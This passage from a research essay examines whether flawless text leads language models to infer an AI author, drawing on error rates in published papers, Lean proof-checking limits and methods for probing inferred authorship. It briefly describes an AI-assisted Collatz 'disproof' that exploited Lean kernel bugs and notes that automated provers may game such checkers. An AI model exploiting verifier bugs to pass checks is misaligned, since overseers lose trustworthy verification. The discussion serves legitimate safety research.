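Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a larger effect with 100 simulated experts writing about a fictional world. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always picked the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to 20%. The method depends on the experts making different mistakes, and Abreu and colleagues noted that real non-experts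 often share misconceptions. If 60% of writers make the same mistake and 40% are right, lowering the temperature to 0.25 reduces the right answer's probability from 40% to 16%.

Low temperature favours likely tokens one at a time, so it can miss the likeliest complete answer. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three answers with 20% each. The second word is likelier, at 60%, but the likeliest answer begins with the first. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) therefore repeatedly rewrote parts of a base model's answer and tended to keep versions to which the model gave a higher overall probability. On mathematics, coding and science questions, this nearly matched, and sometimes beat, training with rewards for correct answers. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and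 Moss (2026) found that simply generating several drafts and keeping the most probable ones reproduced most of the gains of such methods.

Even if the model doesn't predict an AI author at the start, a text made only of likely words may end up looking like an AI's. Suppose an AI author would pick the likeliest next word 70% of the time and a human 60% of the time. If these choices were independent, 50 likeliest words in a row would be about 2,200 times more probable from the AI, enough to raise a 2% estimate that the author is an AI to 98%. Real word choices aren't independent, so the true effect would be smaller. The assumption that AI text is more predictable has some support. Karan and Du cite a finding that models trained with rewards give answers that cluster where the base model's probabilities are high. Predictable wording may also help explain why GPT-3.5, when it always picked the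 likeliest token, credited its article on the future of AI to "an AI writer".

### Rewarding correctness in training

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Talwar and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of this training, which Korbak and colleagues derived in 2022:

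π*(x) = π_base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here π_base(x) is the original model's probability for a text x, r(x) is the text's reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add to 1. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose clean texts score 1, flawed ones score 0, and the other figures are those from the selection example. With β = 0.5, the share of predicted AI authors among all outputs rises from 2% to 11%. With β = 0.2 it is 52%, and with β = 0.1 it is about 65%, the same as if a user had kept only the clean samples. After such training, the share would be higher even for prompts that never mention quality. Hubinger and colleagues count this kind of training as conditioning, though they weren't sure that a model still works as a predictor after training on human feedback.

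Some evidence supports the comparison with selection. Karan and Du cite studies in which base models, given enough attempts, found a right answer more often than models trained with rewards. The training seems mainly to have increased the frequency of right answers that the base models could already produce. But Talwar and colleagues cite work in which models got better at mathematics with rewards that were only weakly, or even negatively, related to correctness. Conditioning on correctness can't explain that improvement. It is also unknown whether the base model would have attributed the answers that training favours to humans or to AI systems.

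No published experiment seems to have varied a request for error-free work and then measured which author a base model infers. Gao and colleagues measured accuracy and toxicity, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* measured output quality. A direct test looks feasible with the method from *Represented but misread* (2026), which asks models whether a human or an AI wrote a text and compares the probabilities they give to the two answers. Researchers could ask a base model the same question after each kind of request, using human and AI texts of equal length and quality for comparison.

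## How free of errors is the best human work?

Published research papers almost always contain at least one mistake that a careful checker can find, though most are minor. A long paper with no mistakes could therefore be much stronger evidence of an AI author than a peer review without typos, if AI systems can write such papers. The evidence is weaker if people have put the paper through systematic checks, which can remove nearly all errors of a particular kind.

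### Mistakes in published AI papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at three leading venues for AI research (the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR). The model listed possible mistakes in a first pass and removed false alarms in a second. The researchers wanted only mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula, an invalid step in a proof or a number in the text that contradicts a table. They told the model to ignore writing quality, so the results don't cover flaws in the writing itself.

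The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and it flagged at least one in 99.2% of papers (2,481). Of the flagged mistakes, 54% were in mathematics. Many were trivial. For example, one paper gave the number of steps in a procedure as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Others were serious. In a 2020 paper on optimal control, one invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results. The checker marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they might change a result or seriously confuse a typical reader. The share of papers with at least one such mistake was lowest at ICLR (23.8%), higher at NeurIPS (30.8%) and highest at TMLR (36.0%).

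Bianchi and colleagues reviewed by hand all 316 possible errors that the checker flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Some false alarms came from converting the papers to plain text. In one case the conversion lost a square root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula. To measure how many errors the checker missed, they planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers, and it found 60% of them.

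### Are fewer than 1% of papers clean?

Only 19 of the 2,500 papers, or 0.8%, had no flags. As with the typo counts, false alarms make the share of clean papers look too small and missed mistakes make it look too large.

The share of papers without mistakes can be roughly estimated if mistakes fall at random. If 83.2% of the checker's flags are right, it finds an average of 3.9 real mistakes per paper, and finds none in about 2% of papers (e^(−3.9)). If it finds only 60% of all mistakes, the average paper has about 6.5, and 0.16% of papers, or one in 640, have none.

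The same formula fits these flags better than it fit typos in peer reviews, where it failed badly because some reviewers are much more careful than others. If flags fell at random, with an average of 4.66 per paper, 0.95% of papers would have none, close to the actual 0.76%. The standard deviation would be 2.2 flags per paper, close to the figure of about 2.0 implied by the standard error that Bianchi and colleagues report. The fit may be better because long papers full of formulas differ less in their error counts than short reviews do, or because GPT-5 tends to list about five problems in any paper it reads.

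*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes asking three language models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most of the articles, and Gemma 3 27B did so for almost every one. The answers depended much more on the model than on the journal.

Bianchi and colleagues have better support for their count, because they checked a sample by hand. However, they drew all 60 papers in that sample from the roughly 27% with at least one potentially substantive flag, so the precision for the other 73% is unknown. If only half of the flags in that 73% were right, about 8% of all papers would have no real mistake among their flags. Allowing for missed mistakes would lower the share of clean papers to about 2%. The estimate of missed mistakes is uncertain too, since planted mistakes may be easier or harder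 to spot than real ones.

AI may also have written parts of the recent papers. The average number of flags per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Longer appendices can't fully explain the rise, because the NeurIPS count also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. Bianchi and colleagues pointed to the pace of publishing (submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for 2026), but did not consider AI writing, which could have pushed the count in either direction after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

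AI writing may explain part of the increase, so the older papers are the better guide to human work, but hardly any of them were free of flags either. If flags were spread randomly across papers, 1.7% would have none at the 2018 ICLR rate and 2.2% at the 2021 NeurIPS rate.

### Statistical errors in psychology

Psychology offers a large sample of human work from before chatbots existed. Psychologists usually report a statistical test as a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend mainly on the amount of data) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The p-value follows from the other two numbers, so a program can recalculate it and check the reported value. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues ran such a program, statcheck, on 30,717 articles for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015).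 It found 258,105 test results in 16,695 of them.

Half of the articles with such results had at least one p-value that didn't match. One in eight had a mismatch large enough to change whether the result counted as statistically significant. These large mismatches were more common among results reported as significant, so wishful thinking, as well as carelessness, may have caused some of them.

The program is stricter than a human checker. In a set of articles that other researchers had checked by hand, statcheck flagged 7.2% of the results it could read, compared with 4.3% flagged as inconsistent in the manual check. Much of the difference arose because statcheck counts "p = .000" as an error, since a p-value can't be exactly zero. The true share of flawed articles may therefore be a little below half. But statcheck detects only one kind of error, and it could read only about two thirds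 of the results in those articles.

Based on these figures, how strongly an error-free paper suggests an AI author depends heavily on which errors count. The table below shows the strongest evidence such a paper could provide under each test, assuming that AI papers always pass.

| The paper has | Human papers that pass | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest probability of an AI author, from a 10% base rate |
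| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No p-value mismatch that affects significance (psychology) | 88% | 1.1 | 11% |
| No potentially substantive flag (AI research) | 73% | 1.4 | 13% |
| No p-value mismatch (psychology) | 50% | 2 | 18% |
| No real mistake among its flags (AI research, estimate) | 2% | 48 | 84% |
| No mistakes at all (AI research, estimate) | 0.16% | 640 | 99% |

People can certainly write a paper whose main results are sound, but they almost never write one without a single wrong symbol or cross-reference. The high figures at the bottom depend on AI papers being flawless, which is doubtful. If only 5% of AI papers had no real mistake among the checker's flags, compared with 2% of human papers, the likelihood ratio would be 2.5 and the probability of an AI author would be 22%. Bianchi and colleagues did not run their checker on AI-written papers for comparison, so the real ratio is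 unknown.

### Checking as an explanation

People can produce much cleaner work than the average paper if enough of them check it. Suppose papers start with an average of 6.5 mistakes, and each round of checking removes 60% of those that remain without adding new ones. About 8% of the papers would be clean after one round, 36% after two, 66% after three and 85% after four. In practice, each round would remove fewer mistakes, because readers often overlook the same ones. Still, a textbook in its fourth edition has had several authors, an editor and thousands of students looking for mistakes, so it could be free of errors without any help from an AI.

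Some journals use statcheck, a program that detects inconsistent p-values, during peer review. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares two psychology journals that did this with two similar journals that did not, using more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistent p-values declined steeply in the journals that used the program. The journals chose whether to use it, so other changes in their policies may have contributed. Before publishing an article, PsychOpen, a publisher of psychology journals, asks authors to correct every inconsistency that statcheck finds.

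If a publisher enforces such a rule, matching p-values are no evidence of who wrote an article. Human and AI articles must both pass the check, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of an AI author stays at the base rate, which is the AI share of the articles that passed. If AI drafts pass more easily than human ones, that share will be higher than the AI share of submissions, for the same reason that keeping only clean samples favours predicted AI authors.

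Checking has also become cheap: the GPT-5 checker cost less than $0.50 per paper. For 240 confirmed mistakes, it proposed 207 corrections, of which 157 were right. Authors who use such tools before publication could make their papers much cleaner than those in the study, which would lower the error rate of the best human work. A predictor trained mostly on older papers would then overestimate how strongly a clean paper points to an AI author.

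A predictor also has to work out from the text alone whether anyone checked it. Polish used to be a clue. In August 2026, the Rust programming language project announced a policy on AI contributions to its main code repository. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, gave as one reason that polished technical work no longer shows effort and understanding. Better clues are a list of referees, a note on the corrections in a new edition or the name of a journal with strict rules. Like other claims of quality, these clues help only as far as they were reliable in the predictor's training data, because an AI can imitate them all.

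### What a proof checker guarantees

The strictest check available for a long argument is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematics as code so that a computer can verify every step. Lean is one of the most widely used. Its kernel, the fairly small program at its core, should accept a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and definitions. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has 2.5 million lines, and human experts review additions to it. A community of mathematicians built most of it without today's AI, even though the figures for ordinary papers give no reason to expect millions of lines of reasoning without an invalid step.

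The guarantee covers only the theorem as stated in the code, which may not be the theorem the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type ℕ, the natural numbers. But in Lean ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. A different mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would then accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

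An expert can spot the zero in two lines of code, but other statements depend on thousands of lines. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means in Lean. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases, and the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works.

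Sometimes the code does not cover the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems had code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything.

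A written proof can contain mistakes that the Lean proof does not, even when the formal theorem is the right one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines AI translation of written proofs into Lean. A translation usually counts as successful if Lean accepts it, even if the AI has changed the argument. The paper also argues that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. One of its examples is OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds. The paper reports that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one.

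Scientific American reported that the Lean certificate for the same result "all but guarantees its correctness". The two accounts are compatible, because a valid Lean proof establishes the theorem if the statement in Lean is right, even if the paper contains errors. A predictor given the paper is processing text that nobody has checked in Lean.

The kernel can have bugs as well. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of numbers generated by a simple rule. Both Lean and an independent checker, nanoda, accepted it. De Moura (2026) explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel and a separate bug in nanoda. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, but the version used was a week out of date.

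Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, noted that people have found similar bugs in many other proof assistants, and knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura, who created Lean, still considered independent checkers worthwhile because it had taken two unrelated bugs to fool both the kernel and the checker. When an OpenAI system later helped find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

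The Collatz bug could be triggered only by sending definitions straight to the kernel, bypassing Lean's ordinary checks. A careless mathematician is unlikely to do that by accident, but a program searching for anything the kernel accepts might well do it. An error that passes machine checking could therefore be better evidence of an AI author than the absence of errors.

Lean's developers have since applied formal proof to the checker itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof of its own consistency. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, as long as the set theory it relies on is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. To guard against those, a developer used AI to translate the kernel into Rust and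 proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Verified software of this kind has a much stronger claim to being error-free than any research paper, but its guarantee also covers only what has been proved.

### When AI writes the proofs

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision. A few years earlier, a long machine-checked proof would have been good evidence that patient human experts wrote it, but now the author may well be an AI.

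On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons and polyhedra. It held that the number of steps needed to travel along a polytope's edges from any corner to any other is at most a polynomial in the dimension and the number of facets (the flat outer faces). Kalai ran an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). The AI disproved it by constructing polytopes on which some journeys take more steps than any polynomial allows.

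In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted the result without looking at the proof, because it came with a Lean certificate. The certificate is an equally good reason to believe the theorem whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Other facts suggest an AI author, namely that experts had worked on the problem for years without success and that AI now writes a great deal of formal mathematics.

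Nobody seems to have published the AI share of all formal proofs, but de Moura's line counts give a rough idea. Anthropic's AI-generated proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines. Tau Ceti, a library with over 3 million, accepts only code written by AI, though humans direct and review its plans, according to Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti* page. Together with Mathlib's 2.5 million, that makes about 18.5 million lines, at least 86% of them written by AI.

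If 86% were the base rate, a predictor shown a valid Lean proof should give an 86% probability to an AI author before considering anything else about the proof. The proof's validity would not change that figure, since code in all three collections has to pass the same check. But line counts overstate the AI share of documents, because a single AI proof is more than five times as long as the whole of Mathlib. A count of theorems would give a much lower figure.

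Human work is also hard to separate from AI work. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, one contributor mentions that Mathlib has credited Aristotle, an AI system for proving theorems, as a co-author of some changes. Another asks whether code still counts as their own if Claude helped with the syntax. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that, for a set of results released in August, the AI produced the mathematical arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

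AI papers without machine-checked proofs also contain mistakes. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues". By mid-November, a sign error had led to the retraction of three of the 722 papers, all three without Lean code. That is under 1% of the roughly 400 unchecked papers. This figure can't be compared with the 4.66 flags per paper in published AI research, because a retraction requires somebody to find a serious error and most of those flags concerned minor slips.

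## How can one measure who a model thinks wrote a text?

Researchers can find out what a model infers about a text's author by asking it, letting it fill in an author's name, comparing how well it predicts the text under different stated authors, or looking for a representation of the author in its internal activations. These methods can give different results even for the same model and text.

### Asking the model

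The simplest method is to ask whether a human or an AI wrote a text and compare the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. The score is the log-odds of an AI author:

log P("AI") − log P("human")

A positive score favours an AI. The score can also show a slight preference that never appears in the answer itself.

In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock tested six base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) and their post-trained versions on three sets of German texts: 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Each set mixed human originals with AI imitations. Students wrote the human messages for the study, and the newspaper articles had apparently never been available in digital form, so the models are unlikely to have memorised either.

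Laubrock measured the models' performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which describes how well a judge separates two classes. Pick an AI text and a human text at random, and let A be the probability that the AI text gets the higher score for being by an AI. Then

d′ = √2 × z(A)

where z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Guessing gives A = 50% and d′ = 0, and A = 76% gives d′ = 1. A negative d′ means that the judge tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A general reluctance to answer "AI" can't produce a negative d′, because it lowers every score equally.

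The models did badly. With a plain prompt, the post-trained versions had a d′ below zero in 13 of 18 combinations of model and text set. Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which means it ranked 76% of the pairs the wrong way round. Most base models were close to chance too. Gemma 3 12B was an exception, with a d′ of 1.64 on the textbook summaries, but post-training cut that to 0.68. Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons, and the average drop across all 18 was 0.34. Other wordings of the prompt gave a similar average, but d′ fell with all three wordings in only eight of the 18 comparisons.

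The answers were even less informative than the scores. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. The OLMo 2 base model labeled 89% of the chat messages as AI-written when the question listed the two options in one order, and none when the order was reversed. Laubrock therefore averaged the scores over both orders.

Reading the scores as probabilities is also risky. Laubrock told the models what share of the texts were by AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of an AI author by 16, whatever the text. The base models multiplied them by only 1.2 to 4, while five of the six post-trained models multiplied them by about 39 to 56,000. Mentioning the human share first roughly halved the shift in log odds in one post-trained model. A 90% score for an AI author may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt as much as the text.

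Newer and larger models are much better at this task. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 15 post-trained models to judge 1,000 human texts and 15,000 AI texts, mostly of 150 to 300 words. In tests with equal numbers of each, accuracy averaged 52.0% for models from 2023 and early 2024, 60.5% for the next generation and 93.7% for models from 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 99.2%. The oldest models mistook more than 80% of AI texts for human writing. The middle generation made the opposite mistake more often, labeling 36.5% of human texts as AI, compared with 3.6% for the newest. The human texts came from a public dataset, so some of them could have been in the newest models' training data.

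Recent models can still fail to recognise short AI texts written to sound human. Laubrock instructed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to write the AI chat messages like someone in a private group chat. In a pilot test, one model recognised at most 7% of its own messages as AI and the other at most 14%, although people ranked 82% of pairs correctly. Opus's confidence ratings were much better than its answers, ranking 69% to 90% of pairs correctly, depending on the prompt.

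Asking a model to explain its verdict also provides little evidence. Yuan and colleagues found that different models cited the same quality of a text, such as clear organisation, to support opposite verdicts. The high accuracy they reported was also for post-trained assistants, and asking a base model who wrote a text is an unnatural test.

### Letting the model name the author

A byline suits a base model better, because many documents have one. The researcher adds "Author:" to a text and sees how the model completes it, as Hubinger and colleagues did with GPT-3.5's article on the future of AI. Some users of base models call a model's ability to infer unstated facts about a writer "truesight".

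The best-known stories involve the base version of GPT-4. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, gave it newly written comments followed by a date and an empty author field, and it filled in Gwern's name. Another user gave it a personal essay formatted as a blog post and asked for several continuations. One was a second post listing beliefs, including some unusual ones the user held. It also listed beliefs the user did not hold and did not mention AI, the user's main interest at the time.

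The essay *Truesight*, which proposes a benchmark for this ability, describes most of the evidence as anecdotal. People share the striking successes without counting the failures. A topic, a place name or the formatting can reveal the author, and a model may have memorized a well-known writer's work. Gwern writes a lot about language models, and base models readily generate that name in text on the subject, so a correct guess may have little to do with style.

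Bylines are also an imperfect test for AI authorship because the model is predicting the printed name, and websites can publish AI text under a human name. If only 5% of AI-written articles were credited to an AI, a model that gave an AI author a probability of 100% should still give an "AI" byline a probability of just 5%.

### Comparing stated authors

Another method avoids asking the model anything. The researcher puts "written by an AI" above a text x, records the probability the model gives to the whole text, and repeats this with "written by a human":

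log P(x | AI label) − log P(x | human label)

If the model treats the labels as true, then by Bayes' rule this difference is how much the text should raise the log-odds of an AI author, whatever the base rate. The method only requires the model to predict text, so it suits a base model.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) made a similar comparison, using characters instead of bylines. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, summarised 30 news articles in one sentence each while playing each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. G. then compared the probability the model gave each summary when instructed to play that character with the probability it gave as its default assistant. The pirate's and the dragon's summaries were much more probable under their own instructions, while the librarian's were almost equally probable in both cases.

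The comparison agreed fairly well with two other measures. It correlated at 0.73 with the distance between the character's activations and the assistant's. The greater that distance, the less often the assistant claimed the character's text as its own (a correlation of −0.88). On average, the assistant put the probability that it had written the librarian's summaries at 89%, and the pirate's at 5%. This agreement is encouraging, but distinguishing a careful human from an AI may be harder, because they write far more alike than a pirate and an assistant do.

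The labels are also a weak point, because a stated author is only a claim and a model may discount it. People often write "by an AI" above a text to present it as a curiosity or a warning, so the comparison may measure how much a text resembles AI writing that people chose to label.

Without labels, the probability a model assigns to a text is an unreliable sign of whether an AI wrote it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) tested this measure on short news summaries, some by the BBC and some by the model under test. When the model could see the original article and instructions, its own summaries were more probable than the human ones in 97% to 99.7% of pairs. Without them, the figure fell to between 32% and 52%, no better than guessing. Ministral-3-8B did worst, perhaps because some of the BBC summaries had been in its training data. Famous passages are also misleading,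 because a model that has memorised them assigns them a very high probability. Yet G. found that the Llama assistant gave almost no probability to having written such passages itself.

Gwern's *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes measuring how much information about the author improves a model's predictions. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the model's activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. The features that stay active across one author's writing on many topics form that author's "persona". A researcher would force author X's persona on the model while it predicts texts by author Y, and measure how much worse its predictions become.

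The loss is measured in bits per character, and each bit halves the probability. Gwern suggests that such a study might find a loss of, for example, 0.01 bits per character. Even a loss that small would be strong evidence over a whole text, because over 500 words, or about 3,000 characters, it adds up to 30 bits, which would make the text about a billion times less probable under the wrong author. The researcher could then tell the model Y's age or country and see how much of the loss disappears.

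The same procedure could force a typical AI persona on a model reading human text. A forced persona might also worsen predictions just by disturbing the model, so the researcher would need to compare its effect with that of random disturbances of the same size.

### Finding the author in the activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's activations, in this case whether an AI wrote the text. Laubrock trained probes on the activations just before the model answered, and tested them on texts that were not used in training. The table gives d′ for each method, with the share of pairs it ranked correctly in brackets. The figures for probes and answers are medians.

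| Texts | Word frequencies | Probes | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat messages | 1.73 (89%) | 1.35 (83%) | −0.22 (44%) | −0.71 (31%) |
| Newspaper segments | near maximum (at least 99%) | 2.66 (97%) | 0.03 (51%) | −0.21 (44%) |
| Textbook summaries | near maximum (at least 99%) | 3.70 (over 99%) | 0.22 (56%) | −0.03 (49%) |

The probes did far better than the models' own answers, but a classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes. The texts are full of clues about the author, and a model's activations have to preserve a great deal about the words it has read. A probe can therefore find information about the author in the activations even if the model hasn't inferred who the author is. This means the probes' advantage doesn't show that the models identified the author and failed to report it.

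If a model represented AI authorship in a general way, a probe trained on one kind of text should also work on another. Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chat messages, and they tended to rate the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. In the Gemma models, their median d′ was −0.46, which means they ranked about 63% of pairs the wrong way round. Probes trained on the chats worked on the news, but only weakly. Word-counting classifiers trained on news articles also reversed on the chats, so the reversal comes from the texts themselves, where features that are more common in AI writing in a newspaper can be more common in human writing in a group chat.

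The reversal even appeared in the answers of a model that had been taught the task. Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news texts with correct labels. Its d′ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chats. Its scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with those of a news probe. Training a model to report authorship can therefore make its reports much more accurate on familiar kinds of text and misleading on others.

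The same caution applies to probes with nearly perfect scores. In the study of news summaries, Ardoin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations. The classifier separated a model's own summaries from human ones in 98.6% to 99.99% of pairs, even without the original article, and it worked across different areas of news. It therefore detects model-written news summaries well, but it does not directly measure the model's expectations.

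### Changing the activations

Steering can show whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. The researcher adds a vector to the model's activations, such as one pointing from typical human texts towards typical AI texts, and watches how the output changes.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, looked for a direction in the model's activations that represents its own authorship. They started with 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, where the model had correctly identified the first as its own and the second as not its own. They took the average difference in activations between the two and removed the parts associated with simple words such as "yes", "no", "me" and "someone".

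Adding the resulting vector in the middle layers made the model claim to have written nearly every text, including human ones, and subtracting it made the model deny writing nearly all of them. Removing the vector's direction from the activations reduced the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, so the model normally relies on something along that direction. The removal had no effect on unrelated questions.

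Ackerman and Panickssery also added the vector only to the activations of the text being judged, not at the point where the model answers. This "colouring" changed the verdict too, so the vector affects how the model processes a text and not just which answer it gives. But the texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, so it may partly represent the style of a helpful assistant.

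Laubrock found no such control over judgements of AI authorship. Steering had a clearer effect than random vectors in six of 17 tests, and in all six, pushing a text towards "AI" made the model more likely to answer "human". Laubrock warned that this adds little new evidence. The vector came from the same point in the model as the answer, so where a model's answers were worse than chance, the vector was bound to push the wrong way.

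Steering experiments have mostly tested how models answer questions about authorship. The theory about predictors concerns what they write next, so a more relevant experiment would steer a base model towards an AI author and examine its continuation.

### Can models recognise their own writing?

Hubinger and colleagues worried that a predictor might detect that its own output came from a model. The base models tested so far have shown little sign of doing so. Ackerman and Panickssery showed models one text at a time. The post-trained Llama model distinguished its own texts from human ones with 57%, 61% and 66% accuracy on three datasets, and did no better than chance on a fourth. The base model was at chance on all four. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model, would have helped to tell the texts apart, but the post-trained model's judgements were unrelated to it.

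*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models recognize their own text by measuring entropy instead of asking them. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it is nearly certain of one. In post-trained models, entropy was three to four times lower on text they were generating than on other text. A base Llama model was about equally uncertain whether it read the post-trained Llama's text or that of other models. In OLMo-3 32B, the difference appeared when developers trained the model on example dialogues. Post-trained models could also tell when someone else had written the start of their answer, but they used a different internal mechanism to report it. Asking a model who wrote a text can therefore miss something that already affects its predictions.

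Studies disagree about whether models can explicitly recognize their own text. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) found much the same pattern of choices whether it asked models which answer they had written or which they preferred. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models were picking whichever answer seemed best. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes models that can pick out their own text from a pair but fail when shown a single text. Yuan and colleagues compared how well models detected their own texts and those of other models from the same generation. Four models were significantly better on their own texts, three significantly worse, and the other eight showed no clear difference.

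In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten post-trained models which of them had written a text. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, which is about chance. On 500-word texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the models often associated high-quality writing with these families. They were inferring the author from the quality of the text, much as the argument about flawless text predicts, but the inference was mostly wrong.

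### A direct test

None of these studies changed the number of errors in a text while keeping everything else the same. Zheng and colleagues did introduce misspellings into prompts, and Sinha and colleagues introduced wrong totals, but both measured only the quality of what the models wrote next. A direct test would vary only the errors in a text and measure which author the model attributes the text to.

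The researchers would need human texts that the model can't have seen, and AI texts of the same length on the same topics. They would make several versions of each, with perhaps zero, one, three and ten errors per 500 words, and put surface errors and errors of substance in separate versions. People should make the corrections, because a language model would also change the style. Another set of versions would replace the same number of words with harmless synonyms, to check that any effect comes from the errors and not from the editing. *Truesight* recommends hiding names and standardising formatting and punctuation. The researchers would have to do this before adding errors, because doing it afterwards would remove some of them.

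Each version would then get an author score, both from a direct question in several wordings and from a comparison of stated authors. The main result is the difference in log-odds between the clean and the flawed version of the same text. If the model judges each text simply as clean or flawed, Bayes' rule predicts

difference = ln [P(clean | AI) / P(clean | human)] + ln [P(flawed | human) / P(flawed | AI)]

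The base rate cancels out, so nobody needs to know it. In the earlier model of 500-word reviews, 31% of human texts and 95% of AI texts are clean, so the difference should be about 1.1 + 2.6 = 3.7. If the AI makes 1.2 errors per 1,000 words instead of 0.1, it should be only about 1.0.

Most of the 3.7 difference arises because mistakes suggest a human, and less than a third because clean text suggests an AI. A large difference alone would therefore not support the worry about error-free requests. The researchers should also compare the clean versions with ordinary texts from the same source, which contain errors at their natural rate.

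The researchers would need to measure continuations separately. They would cut each version at the same place, have a base model continue it many times, and count the errors in the continuations. They would also run the continuations through an AI-text classifier, trained on the same genre because of the reversal between news and chats. If a clean opening leads only to fewer errors, the model may just be matching the error rate of the text so far. If the continuations also become more AI-like in ways unrelated to errors, a change in the inferred author explains the result better. In that case, adding a credible human byline to the clean opening should undo some of the change.

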